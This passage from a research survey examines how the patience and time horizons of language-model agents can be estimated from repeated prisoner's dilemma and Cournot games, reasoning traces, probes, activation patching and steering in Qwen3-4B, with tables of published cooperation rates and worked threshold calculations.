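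| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The first two columns describe the same game, because a match with no chance of continuing lasts one round. People played the two versions alike. The models cooperated twice as often in the die version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 percent to 100 percent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that wording about the future prompted cooperation even when no further round was possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 98.7 percent cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.75 is therefore not evidence that its choices took later rounds into account.

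The two Claude models also account for most of the apparent effect of random endings. The other four averaged 16 percent in matches of exactly two rounds and 20 percent in the matching die sessions. For four rounds, the fixed end had the higher average, at 18 percent compared with 14 percent for the random one. Small differences mean little because each model's one-round figures come from only 32 choices each. DeepSeek-V3's 12.5 and 3.1 percent, for example, represent four choices and one choice.

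The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost everywhere. Backward induction could explain this in matches with a fixed end, but not in matches that end at random, which have no known last round to start from. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a perfectly patient agent expects 260 points from cooperating with a Grim partner and 205 from defecting. If it believes its partner either plays Grim or always defects, it should open with cooperation when it assigns Grim a probability of at least 31 percent. Apparently, the two models either assigned Grim a lower probability than that or ignored the later rounds. Both models are old by December 2026 standards. GPT-5's cooperation in Pal and colleagues' open-ended games shows that reasoning before answering does not always lead to defection.

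### A last round that only the researchers knew

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined the transcripts of their own earlier benchmark. It included a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which seven models exchanged messages before each move. The first release described the games as having a random length with an upper limit that the players knew, and it compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The transcripts showed that every game had in fact run for exactly 15 rounds, and that the prompt had given the current round number but no information about the end of the game.

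The models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of their valid moves. A player cannot reason back from a last round it doesn't know about, and if it thinks the game will probably continue, cooperating with a partner that reciprocates can be its best strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the original benchmark, which had made the cooperation look like a large departure from rational play, due either to a failure to reason back from the end or to a willingness to give up points. The high cooperation rate still describes what the models did, but it is not evidence of a mistake or of foresight.

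The audit also found that a limit on response length had produced a false drop in cooperation. The researchers had capped each response at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text. Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded the empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78 percent of its moves. Overall cooperation in the recorded data fell to 76 percent, which a reader could easily have mistaken for cooperation unravelling as the end approached. Among valid answers, cooperation was 89 percent in rounds 9 and 10 and 90 percent in rounds 11 to 15. The first release had claimed that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun have retracted that claim.

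### Prompts with no horizon

If the prompt does not mention a horizon, the agent has to assume one, and it may not assume the same one every time. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games. In the resource-sharing game, agents bid for parts of a fixed supply, so they all save money if they all lower their bids by the same proportion. In the Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and every unit earns less as total production rises.

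With two identical firms, the payoff in one version of the Cournot game is

own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

Two firms that each produce 5 units earn 25 each, and neither can gain by changing its quantity alone. If both cut output to 3.75 units, they earn about 28.1 each. A firm that then raises its output to 5.625 earns 31.6, while its partner earns 21.1. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many degrees of cooperation. Its threshold with a Grim partner is about 0.53.

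When the prompt told agents to maximise the current round's payoff and ignore the future, they played their best response each round and settled on actions where neither agent could gain by changing its action alone. When the prompt gave a number of rounds and asked for the highest total, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. With no information about the number of rounds, they acted as if "randomly interpolating between myopic and long-term play", which made the games unstable. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the model.

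Yao and colleagues give no figures for this drift. If it is common, an average over games whose prompt states no horizon mixes two kinds of play in unknown proportions. A cooperation rate of 50 percent could come from an agent that is moderately cooperative in every game, or from one that plays half its games as if no more rounds would follow.

The Cournot game can also show a gradual retreat from cooperation that a choice between two moves would hide. In a ten-round game with a known end, one agent raised its output from the cooperative 3.75 to 4.5 in round 9, about 40 percent of the way to its best reply. In round 10 it produced 5.25, the best reply to a partner producing 4.5. Yao and colleagues read this as concern for the partner fading in proportion to the rounds left. However, that rule allows a weight of at most 0.2 on the partner's payoff in round 9, while the agent's output implies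 0.6, so a sharp drop at the very end describes this game better than a steady decline.

### What the prompt has to state

The prompt should give either the number of the last round or the chance of stopping after each one. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), games ran for 30 rounds, but the model knew only that there was a good chance of another round. That could mean a 60 percent chance or a 95 percent chance, which would make the expected length 2.5 rounds or 20. Hiding the true length is a reasonable way to avoid endgame effects, as long as the researchers judge the play by what the agent knew.

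A prompt that announces the last round also needs to include the current round number and a statement that the partners will not meet again. The agent's goal matters just as much. Pal and colleagues' ten-round prompt defined the reward as total points but did not instruct the models to maximise it, so a model that cooperated in round 10 did not disobey an instruction. In the version with "several rounds", adding such an instruction stopped three of the five models from cooperating in the first round. Nobody has shown whether it would make them defect throughout a ten-round game or only at the end.

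Even with a complete prompt, some explanations fit the agent's play equally well, and separating them requires at least two versions of the game. The table shows the expected play when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the partner cooperates until the agent defects.

| Agent | Ten rounds, known end | 95 percent chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the current round | Defects throughout | Defects throughout |
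| Reasons back from the end and expects its partner to do the same | Defects throughout | Can cooperate throughout |
| Wants points, values later rounds and trusts its partner | Defects only in round 10 | Cooperates throughout |
| Cooperates out of habit | Cooperates throughout | Cooperates throughout |

The two versions should differ only in the line about the ending. Zheng and colleagues' one-round matches show why a third version is useful, one that keeps the random-ending wording but has no chance of continuing. If an agent cooperates as often in that version as it does with a 95 percent chance of continuing, its cooperation comes from the wording rather than the prospect of later rounds.

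## Estimating a discount factor from repeated play

The workshop's owner could estimate the purchasing agent's patience as a single number by making cheating gradually more profitable and noting when the agent stops dealing honestly. The calculation takes only a few lines, but the result depends heavily on what the agent expects from the supplier. Also, four of the five models tested this way never reached a usable stopping point at the start of the game.

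### From a stopping point to a number

Pal and colleagues used a set of payoffs that suits this purpose. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays x each, and a lone defector gets 10 + x while the cooperator gets 0. Switching to defection therefore always gains the agent x and costs its partner 10, whatever the partner does. With a Grim partner, the usual threshold becomes

d ≥ (10 + x − 10) / (10 + x − x) = x/10

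Tit for tat gives the same threshold. An agent that defects once against it and then accepts a round of punishment earns 10 + x and then 0, instead of 10 in both rounds, so cooperation is worthwhile when 10d ≥ x. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two strategies have different thresholds, and a researcher would need to know which strategy the agent expected its opponent to use.

Suppose the prompt states a continuation probability of 0.9, and the agent cooperates at x = 6 but defects at x = 7. Its effective discount factor lies between 0.6 and 0.7, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 2.5 to 3.3 rounds. Dividing the effective discount factor by 0.9 gives the agent's own discount factor, between 0.67 and 0.78.

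The method is imprecise for patient agents. At x = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so an agent that still cooperates there could have a horizon of ten rounds or a thousand. Distinguishing a horizon of 20 rounds from one of 100 would require payoffs with x between 9.5 and 9.9 and a continuation probability of at least 0.99. The continuation probability would have to be that high because an agent's effective discount factor cannot exceed it unless the agent values later points more than present ones.

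### What the agent expects from its partner

The estimate above assumes that the agent is sure its partner will reciprocate. Now suppose it thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or to defect in every round. Against Grim, cooperating beats defecting by

10/(1 − d) − [10 + x + dx/(1 − d)] = (10d − x)/(1 − d)

Against a constant defector, opening with cooperation loses x in the first round and nothing after that. With even odds, cooperation is worthwhile when the possible gain is at least as large as the possible loss:

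(10d − x)/(1 − d) ≥ x

Multiplying out gives 10d − x ≥ x − dx, and therefore

d ≥ 2x / (10 + x)

This threshold is 0.75 at x = 6 and 0.82 at x = 7. Dividing both values by 0.9 gives a range of 0.83 to 0.92 for the agent's own discount factor, based on the same two choices. This range does not overlap with the first one. If p is the chance that the partner reciprocates, the general threshold is x / (10p + (1 − p)x).

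| What the agent expects | Threshold for d | Agent's own factor if it stops between x = 6 and x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner certainly reciprocates | x/10 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Even odds of Grim or constant defection | 2x/(10 + x) | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| One chance in four of Grim | 4x/(10 + 3x) | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Partner certainly plays Forgiver | x/(10 − x) | No possible value |

The last row covers Forgiver because Claude Sonnet 4 plays that strategy, which punishes a defector for only one round if the defector keeps defecting. Above x = 5, exploiting Forgiver earns more points than cooperating with it, however patient the agent is. An agent that expected to meet Forgiver and still cooperated at x = 6 could not be doing so to maximize its points.

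Economists call the even-odds version the risk-dominance threshold. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) describes it as a stricter condition that players may need to meet before they cooperate, since mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium and still look too risky to try. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives another critical discount factor, for players who can talk before they choose their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) added players while keeping the minimum discount factor for cooperation constant, and cooperation still fell. A researcher who used only the basic threshold would have concluded that people in larger groups were less patient.

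A second continuation probability would help separate patience from distrust. An agent that stops at about x = 6.5 when the probability is 0.9 could have a discount factor of 0.72 and fully trust its partner, or a discount factor of 0.88 and give its partner even odds of cooperating. When the probability is 0.6, it should stop at about x = 4.3 in the first case and about x = 3.6 in the second. These values differ by only about 0.7, so the test needs fractional values of x. The comparison also works only if the agent's opinion of its partner is the same at both probabilities.

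### What five models did as defection became more profitable

Pal and colleagues ran the series for every whole number x from 0 to 10, using their original prompt, which gave no continuation probability. Any discount factor estimated from these data is therefore an effective discount factor that includes the model's own estimate of how long the game will last. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated at selected values of x.

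| Model | Previous round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None (opening move) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | None (opening move) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 | None (opening move) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | None (opening move) | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None (opening move) | 50 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 24 | 5 | 14 |
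| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both defected | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Both defected | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | Both defected | 50 | 50 | 36 | 28 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | Both defected | 50 | 47 | 36 | 24 | 19 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both defected | 50 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four models almost always cooperated in the first round at x = 9. Taken at face value, this implies an effective horizon of at least ten rounds if they trusted their partner to cooperate, and at least 19 if they gave it even odds of cooperating.

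The results at x = 10 cast doubt on that reading. At that value, mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation, and a lone defector gets 20. No discount factor below 1 makes cooperation worthwhile, yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama each opened with it 50 times out of 50. Their cooperation at x = 9 is therefore poor evidence of patience. GPT-5 opened with cooperation 48 times at x = 9 but only 8 times at x = 10. Its choices fit a horizon of at least ten rounds, but they also fit a rule that involves no discounting, which is to cooperate whenever mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

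Only Gemini's opening moves show an approximate stopping point below x = 9. Its rate of opening with cooperation fell to about half between x = 7 (28 times) and x = 8 (24 times). This implies an effective discount factor of 0.7 to 0.8 if reciprocation is assumed to be certain, or 0.82 to 0.89 if it is assumed to have even odds. But after a round in which both players cooperated, Gemini always cooperated again at every value up to x = 9. A partner that has just cooperated cannot be a constant defector, so x/10 is the better threshold here, and it implies a factor of at least 0.9. Gemini's opening defections may therefore reflect a low expectation of reciprocation rather than a low discount factor. An agent with an effective factor of 0.95 should open with cooperation at x = 7 if its estimated chance of reciprocation is at least 12 percent, but at x = 9 that chance must be at least 47 percent.

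Gemini's choices at x = 10 make this account less convincing. After mutual cooperation, it still cooperated 46 times out of 50, even though it could have earned 20 points immediately and at least 10 in every later round by defecting.

The moves after mutual defection make it even harder to assign each model a single discount factor. GPT-4o restored cooperation 47 times at x = 1 and five times at x = 2. If a researcher assumed that the partner would also return to cooperation, this drop would put GPT-4o's discount factor between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with at least 0.9 from its opening moves. Pal and colleagues consider the models' adjustments largely in line with theory. That is a fair description of the direction of most adjustments, but together they do not imply a consistent discount factor.

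### Kindness

An agent that cares about its partner's points will cooperate at higher values of x than its patience alone would justify. Suppose it values each point for its partner at a times a point of its own. The threshold with a Grim partner falls from x/10 to

(x − 10a) / (10 − ax)

With a = 0.2, stopping between x = 6 and x = 7 implies that the agent's own factor is between 0.51 and 0.65, not between 0.67 and 0.78. Modest goodwill therefore shifts the estimate by more than the width of the original range.

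Playing a single round of the game at each value of x would measure this goodwill, because an agent that weighs points in this way should cooperate up to x = 10a. Pal and colleagues ran a single-round game only at the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where Llama always cooperated. Goodwill is likely to matter in longer games too. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* tested its effect on people by sorting them into groups, and found that prosocial players could sustain high levels of cooperation when they played only with each other.

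Measuring the agent's expectations would deal with the other half of the problem. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) collected both strategies and beliefs from GPT-4o in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. GPT-4o was significantly more cooperative than human participants in all three. In a repeated game, a researcher could ask the model how likely its partner is to reciprocate and use the answer as p in the general threshold. The model may not act on the belief it states, so it would be worth changing the partner's described record and checking that the stated belief and the stopping point change together.

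### Recognising the game

A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may reproduce a strategy it has read about. Pal and colleagues used neutral wording, but a model could still identify the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. A request for expert play was also apparently enough to bring out a different stock strategy. When the researchers added the sentence "Play like a pro", which contains no information about payoffs or time, Llama's strategy changed to Grim. Claude had always cooperated after exploiting its partner, but now cooperated in that situation only five times out of 50.

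The natural control is to present the same payoffs as a different problem, such as two firms sharing a water supply, and check whether the stopping point stays the same. Cook and colleagues did this for job search, and their estimates changed a great deal. Multiplying every payoff by the same number is an even simpler check, because it leaves all the thresholds unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used this kind of scaling with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round games. According to Pal and colleagues' review of the study, the strategies depended strongly on the size of the payoffs and on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese, neither of which should affect a discount factor.

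### Copying the visible history

Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a long record of mutual cooperation may produce more cooperation regardless of the payoffs. The amount of history shown does affect play. When Pal and colleagues showed Llama only the last round, it returned to cooperation after mutual defection about half the time. When they showed it the last two rounds, it did so every time, whatever had happened in the earlier round. Claude always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation when shown only that round, but never did when also shown that its partner had exploited it in the round before.

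*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the length of the visible history more widely, with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B scored 200 in the prisoner's dilemma at eight of nine history lengths and about 119 at the other. Llama 3.3 showed almost the same pattern, scoring about 114 at one length. An agent has a good reason to defect when its partner sees too little of the past to punish a defection, so these differences need not come from copying.

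To isolate copying, a researcher could tell the agent that its partner is a program that plays Grim and then show it either one or nine earlier rounds of mutual cooperation. The correct choice is the same in both cases, so any extra cooperation after nine rounds must come from something other than the payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the persona, the instructions and the format of the agent's memory, with 30 simulations per condition. The agents play against four fixed strategies or against copies of themselves. Running the same variations with a stated continuation probability would show how much an estimated discount factor depends on the prompt.

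### Disbelief in the stated ending

The calculation also assumes that the agent acts on the stated continuation probability. If the stated probability is 0.9 but the agent acts as if it were 0.8, stopping between x = 6 and x = 7 implies an own discount factor of 0.75 to 0.88 instead of 0.67 to 0.78.

People often seem to doubt that the chance of stopping stays constant. Duffy and colleagues had 100 students and 149 online workers play 24 repeated games against a program that everyone knew would play Grim. If cooperation is worthwhile in the first round of such a game, it is worthwhile in every round. Yet many subjects cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they expected the game to end soon. Among the students, this pattern became more common with experience, rising from 10 percent of games in the first half of the experiment to 14 percent in the second. A researcher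 who looked only at later rounds would have mistaken these defections for impatience.

A model that made the same bet would cooperate less as the round number rose, even though the stated chance of stopping stayed the same. Researchers could check this directly by asking the model for the probability of another round at several points in the game, or by removing the round number from the prompt.

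### Errors in the calculation

Even with a known partner and a clear rule for ending the game, the agent still has to compare two streams of payoffs. The threshold in Duffy and colleagues' game was 0.5, and all subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules before they played. Only two of the 100 students and one of the 149 online workers made the best choice every time. When the continuation probability was 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, which would imply discount factors of at least 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. About half of each group also cooperated at least once after defecting, although the program never cooperated again once a subject had defected.

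Duffy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 101 students in a supervised laboratory, using longer games and giving subjects four games in a row at each continuation probability. Three students played perfectly. If people make this many mistakes against a fully predictable partner, a discount factor estimated from their choices against an unpredictable one is unlikely to be precise. The same caution should apply to models until someone tests them in this way.

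A single-player task with the same payoffs and delays would measure these errors in models. The agent could choose between two machines. One pays 10 in every round while the agent stays with it. The other pays 10 + x once and x in every round after that, and an agent that switches to it cannot return. The stated chance of another round is 0.9. This is the same decision as playing against Grim, but without a partner that the agent might trust, like or recognise from a textbook. The difference between an agent's stopping points in the two tasks would show how much the partner matters. A third version, with a program as the partner, would help separate the effect of the social setting from the effect of uncertainty about the partner's strategy.

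Random errors also blur the stopping point, so a researcher would normally fit a curve instead of looking for a clean switch. A common choice is

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × advantage))

where "advantage" is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, and λ measures how sharply the agent responds to it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ to the choices of seven models, and their audit explains why such numbers need care. Their formula for the prisoner's dilemma contained a discount constant of 0.91 that they had chosen themselves. The value of λ also changes when the payoffs change scale, and the fit ignores any learning during the game. They now treat λ as a summary of play under particular payoffs and not as a measure of how rational a model is. A fitted discount factor deserves the same treatment unless it survives changes to the payoffs, the story and the partner.

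### Whether patience scores predict repeated play

One way to validate an estimate from repeated play is to compare it with a separate measure of patience. In people, the two only sometimes agree. There is little reason to expect agreement in most laboratory games, because the rounds are seconds apart and subjects receive the money for all rounds at once.

Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, solved this problem by spreading out the payments. Subjects made all their decisions in one session but received the payoffs from successive rounds weekly or monthly. Those paid weekly cooperated more, as theory predicts for players with higher discount factors. This is the clearest evidence that time preferences can affect cooperation. The result is a little puzzling, though, because at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, moving from weekly to monthly payments lowers the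 discount factor per round by less than 0.01, which should rarely move anyone across a threshold for cooperation. The subjects must have discounted much more steeply than that, or reacted to the monthly delay in some other way.

Duffy and colleagues instead measured patience with a questionnaire that asked subjects how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more in the future. They also gave subjects seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Among subjects who solved four or fewer, each extra point on the patience scale was associated with a 4-percentage-point rise in the probability of cooperating for students and a 3-percentage-point rise for online workers, though the result for online workers was only marginally significant. Patience had no significant effect among subjects who solved more than four. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the game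 hard behave as they do outside the laboratory, while the others respond to the stated probabilities.

Reasoning ability may predict cooperation better than patience does. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered patience, risk tolerance, personality and cognitive ability in a ten-round game, and found that a pair's average score on an intelligence test predicted how much the pair cooperated. A study of language models would also need to control for ability, since stronger models tend to give more orderly answers to money questions and may play repeated games differently.

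No published study appears to measure both patience and repeated play in the same language models and test whether one predicts the other. Fish and colleagues came closest. Alongside their money questions, they ran a repeated pricing game to score how far models collude, and they separately checked whether each model could find the most profitable price when it had no competitor. But long games between several agents are expensive to run, so the pricing game was a small addition with preliminary results, and they did not make comparing patience with play a main focus.

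GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in both Fish and colleagues' money test and Pal and colleagues' payoff series, which allows a rough comparison. In the money test, their annual discount rates were all between 4.9 and 6.9 percent, with Gemini's in the middle. In the payoff series at x = 8, Gemini cooperated in the first round about half the time, while the other three almost always did. Gemini therefore stands out in the game but not in the money test. Four models with such similar rates cannot show whether the two measures are correlated, and the money test asked the models to choose for a user. Detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 models, and more if many came from the same few companies and shared much of their training.

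## Time horizons in reasoning text and internal activations

Suppose the workshop's agent cheats its supplier when honest dealing would have earned more in the long run. It may have given little weight to later orders, or it may have expected the supplier to cheat first. Because the move is the same in both cases, researchers have looked for the difference in the text a model writes before it moves and in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Both kinds of evidence can rule out some explanations of a choice, but researchers have not yet derived a discount factor from either.

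### What the models wrote before they moved

Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models write a short rationale before every move in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which produced 31,949 rationales. They gave a random tenth of these to two other language models to code. Each coder marked whether a rationale referred explicitly, implicitly or not at all to the remaining rounds or the chance of stopping. The coders agreed on 84 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

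By this count, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 94 percent of its rationales and OpenAI's model in 76 percent. Gemini was also more often explicit (53 percent against 31). The overall mention rates are lower for rationales on which both coders agreed, at about 70 and 58 percent, so the gap between the companies is less certain than it first appears. Each company's figures also combine two models. The OpenAI sample is too large to have come from GPT-4o mini alone and must include the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

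The table uses the agreed labels. It shows how often the models cooperated, with the number of rationales in brackets.

| Chance of stopping | OpenAI, horizon mentioned | OpenAI, not mentioned | Gemini, horizon mentioned | Gemini, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% (380) | 87% (272) | 87% (696) | 85% (381) |
| 10%, random players added | 89% (120) | 73% (59) | 93% (213) | 14% (22) |
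| 25% | 82% (55) | 78% (74) | 63% (120) | 82% (98) |
| 75% | 100% (3) | 100% (7) | 1% (146) | 0% (2) |
| All | 91.0% (558) | 83.7% (412) | 75% (1,175) | 81% (503) |

OpenAI's models cooperated more often when they mentioned the horizon, as the shadow of the future would predict in a long game. Gemini cooperated less often overall when it mentioned the horizon, but only because 146 of its mentions came from the 75 percent tournament, where it almost never cooperated. In the other tournaments, Gemini cooperated 86 percent of the time with a mention and 81 percent without one. The totals therefore depend heavily on which tournaments the rationales came from.

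Comparisons within a tournament have a similar problem. A model whose partner has just defected may write about the partner instead of the horizon, and it will probably defect whatever it writes. This could explain why, when random players kept joining, Gemini cooperated only three of the 22 times its rationale left out the horizon. A fair comparison would match rationales by game history.

Mentioning the horizon also doesn't show that the model used it sensibly. The prompt stated the stopping probability before every move, so a model could repeat it without using it. One GPT-4o mini rationale included the 75 percent chance of the game ending, but the model cooperated anyway because this "could foster trust". Claude 3 Haiku, which played in one tournament, described a 10 percent chance of ending as "high" and defected for the immediate payoff.

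### Whether the text causes the move

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that writing the rationale is how the model reaches its decision. The model writes the rationale first, and its later words depend on its earlier ones. Their best evidence comes from the 75 percent tournament, where Gemini 2.5 Flash once miscalculated the expected length of the game as four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. In the coded sample, this was the only time it mentioned the horizon in that tournament and still cooperated. If the text had no influence, it would be a strange coincidence for the arithmetic error to occur on the one unusual move.

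The causation could also be reversed, since a model already inclined to cooperate might produce a number that justified cooperating. To help settle this, a researcher could change "four rounds" to "1.33 rounds", keep the preceding text unchanged, and let the model finish the rationale and choose again. Payne and Alloui-Cros made no such edits, so their evidence for causation is correlational.

### Following a belief through a reasoning trace

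In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube interfered with the model's reasoning text. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, in 250 iterated prisoner's dilemma games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model played 50 games each against tit for tat, Grim, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a random player. Each game ran for 30 rounds, but the model did not know this. The full prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round, which the paper's main text describes only as a good chance.

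The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about its move. They used the probabilities it gave to the answers to track how its belief and its decision developed. In a typical trace, its belief settled 29 percent of the way through against the constant defector and 88 percent through against tit for tat. Its decision settled only at 98 percent. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse.

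That order is consistent with belief causing the move but does not prove it. For firmer evidence, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the rest of the trace changed. In a round against the constant cooperator, deleting the sentence that noted the opponent's steady cooperation altered the later sentences in which the model concluded what type of opponent it faced. At least some of the written reasoning therefore affects the text that follows, but this test did not measure its effect on the final move.

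These readings help to separate distrust from impatience. Against tit for tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. Someone who saw only the moves might call the model short-sighted. But consider a round after both players have defected, when tit for tat is about to defect again. An agent that cooperates now and defects next round earns 0 and then 5, instead of 1 and 1. This is worthwhile when

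5d ≥ 1 + d, so d ≥ 0.25

With a 70 percent chance of another round, constant defection is the best reply to tit for tat only if the agent is extremely impatient, with its own discount factor below 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36.

A mistaken belief about the opponent is the more likely explanation. The probability the model gave to tit for tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, as it increasingly took its opponent for a constant defector, against which even a perfectly patient agent should defect. When it identified tit for tat correctly, it tended to cooperate. In about 95 percent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the trace and then changed its answer. The mistake is partly excusable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat and a constant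 defector look identical.

The study provides much less evidence about future payoffs, because the researchers did not look for an internal representation of later rewards, the continuation probability or the number of rounds the model expected. The model did write out expected-payoff calculations, usually after reviewing the history and guessing the opponent's type. When the opponent's type was hard to identify, the model reviewed the history repeatedly, so these calculations came towards the end of the trace.

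The other evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The lens detected the words "forever" and "permanent" towards the end of traces. In 68 percent of rounds, it detected them although the model never wrote them. They could refer to Grim's permanent punishment, but the researchers interpret them as a sign of giving up, and the lens cannot distinguish the two meanings. Words about punishment are no better as a measure of expected consequences, since they appeared in 74 percent of trace segments against the random player, which never punishes anyone, and in 68 percent against Grim. Nobody has yet suppressed these concepts inside the model to see whether its moves change.

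### Locating temporal preference in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for temporal preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model has 36 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It does not write out its reasoning before answering, which makes it easier to line up the activations from two similar prompts.

The researchers began with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations at one layer. The probes distinguished short-term from long-term options that contained no words about time, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". Their accuracy rose from about 80 percent at layer 0 to 99.2 percent at layer 26. With randomly shuffled labels, it stayed at about 50 percent. The probes were also over 95 percent accurate at layer 26 on new questions that did mention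 time.

The distinction is clearly present in the activations, but 80 percent accuracy at layer 0 suggests that a probe can detect much of it from the wording alone. The labels also describe the options rather than the model's choices, so a model that recognised long-term options perfectly but had no preference for them could give the same result.

The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network affect the answer. They ran the model on two investment prompts that led to different answers, copied one component's activation from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved. Attention components carry information between parts of the text, and the one in layer 24 had the largest effect across 71 pairs of prompts. Inserting the wrong activation there had an effect of about 0.56, where 1 is roughly a complete change of answer. The attention component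 in layer 21 had the next largest effect, about 0.31. Restoring the right activation in an otherwise wrong run usually moved the answer less than inserting a wrong activation in an otherwise right run, which suggests that the information travels by several routes.

Probing, patching and a gradient-based method that estimates effects with less compute all pointed to layers 17 to 35. This range covers more than half of the network, so the result for layer 24 is more informative. But layer 24's attention component also mattered in a separate task, where the model had to say whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. The component may help the model judge time or pick between two answers without storing a preference. A probe could also read the reliability of a chain of reasoning, an unrelated property, from layers 19 to 31.

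The patching results mostly concern stated time horizons. Both prompts gave a horizon in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in ten. In those ten pairs, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22, and the later components that had mattered in the full set contributed very little. Ten pairs are weak evidence about the model's preference when no horizon is given.

### Steering the answers

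Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to change the preference. From a probe, they took the direction in activation space that separates long-term from short-term options, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it answered:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Adding the direction made long-term answers more likely, and subtracting it made short-term ones more likely. The effect was largest at layer 22 with a strength of 50. The score, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the long-term answer, rose from 0.17 to 1.39. The odds therefore grew by a factor of

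e^(1.39 − 0.17) = e^1.22 ≈ 3.4

For a question with the average score, this raises the probability of the long-term answer from about 54 to 80 percent. The model's output degraded at a strength of 60, so the strength could not be increased much further.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, perhaps because the model is still computing its answer at the earlier layers and has largely determined it by layer 26. A researcher who steered only at layer 26 because the probe was most accurate there would have concluded that steering hardly works.

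The test used 20 forced-choice questions and did not measure how much extra money the model required for a longer wait, so the result does not show that the model became 3.4 times more patient. The direction may partly represent a preference for strategic-sounding language. Adding it moved the model's open-ended answers towards talk of strategy, and subtracting it moved them towards dealing with emergencies. The researchers warn that the direction may capture features that are merely correlated with time. Similarly, in Cook and colleagues' job-search experiments, vectors meant to represent patience had effects that were hard to distinguish from those of vectors for risk tolerance.

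A better test would add the direction while the model answers the money questions with varying sums, and check whether the sums at which it switches its choice shift as a lower discount rate predicts. A similar test could be run in a repeated game by gradually making defection more profitable.

### Why a readable signal may not drive the choice

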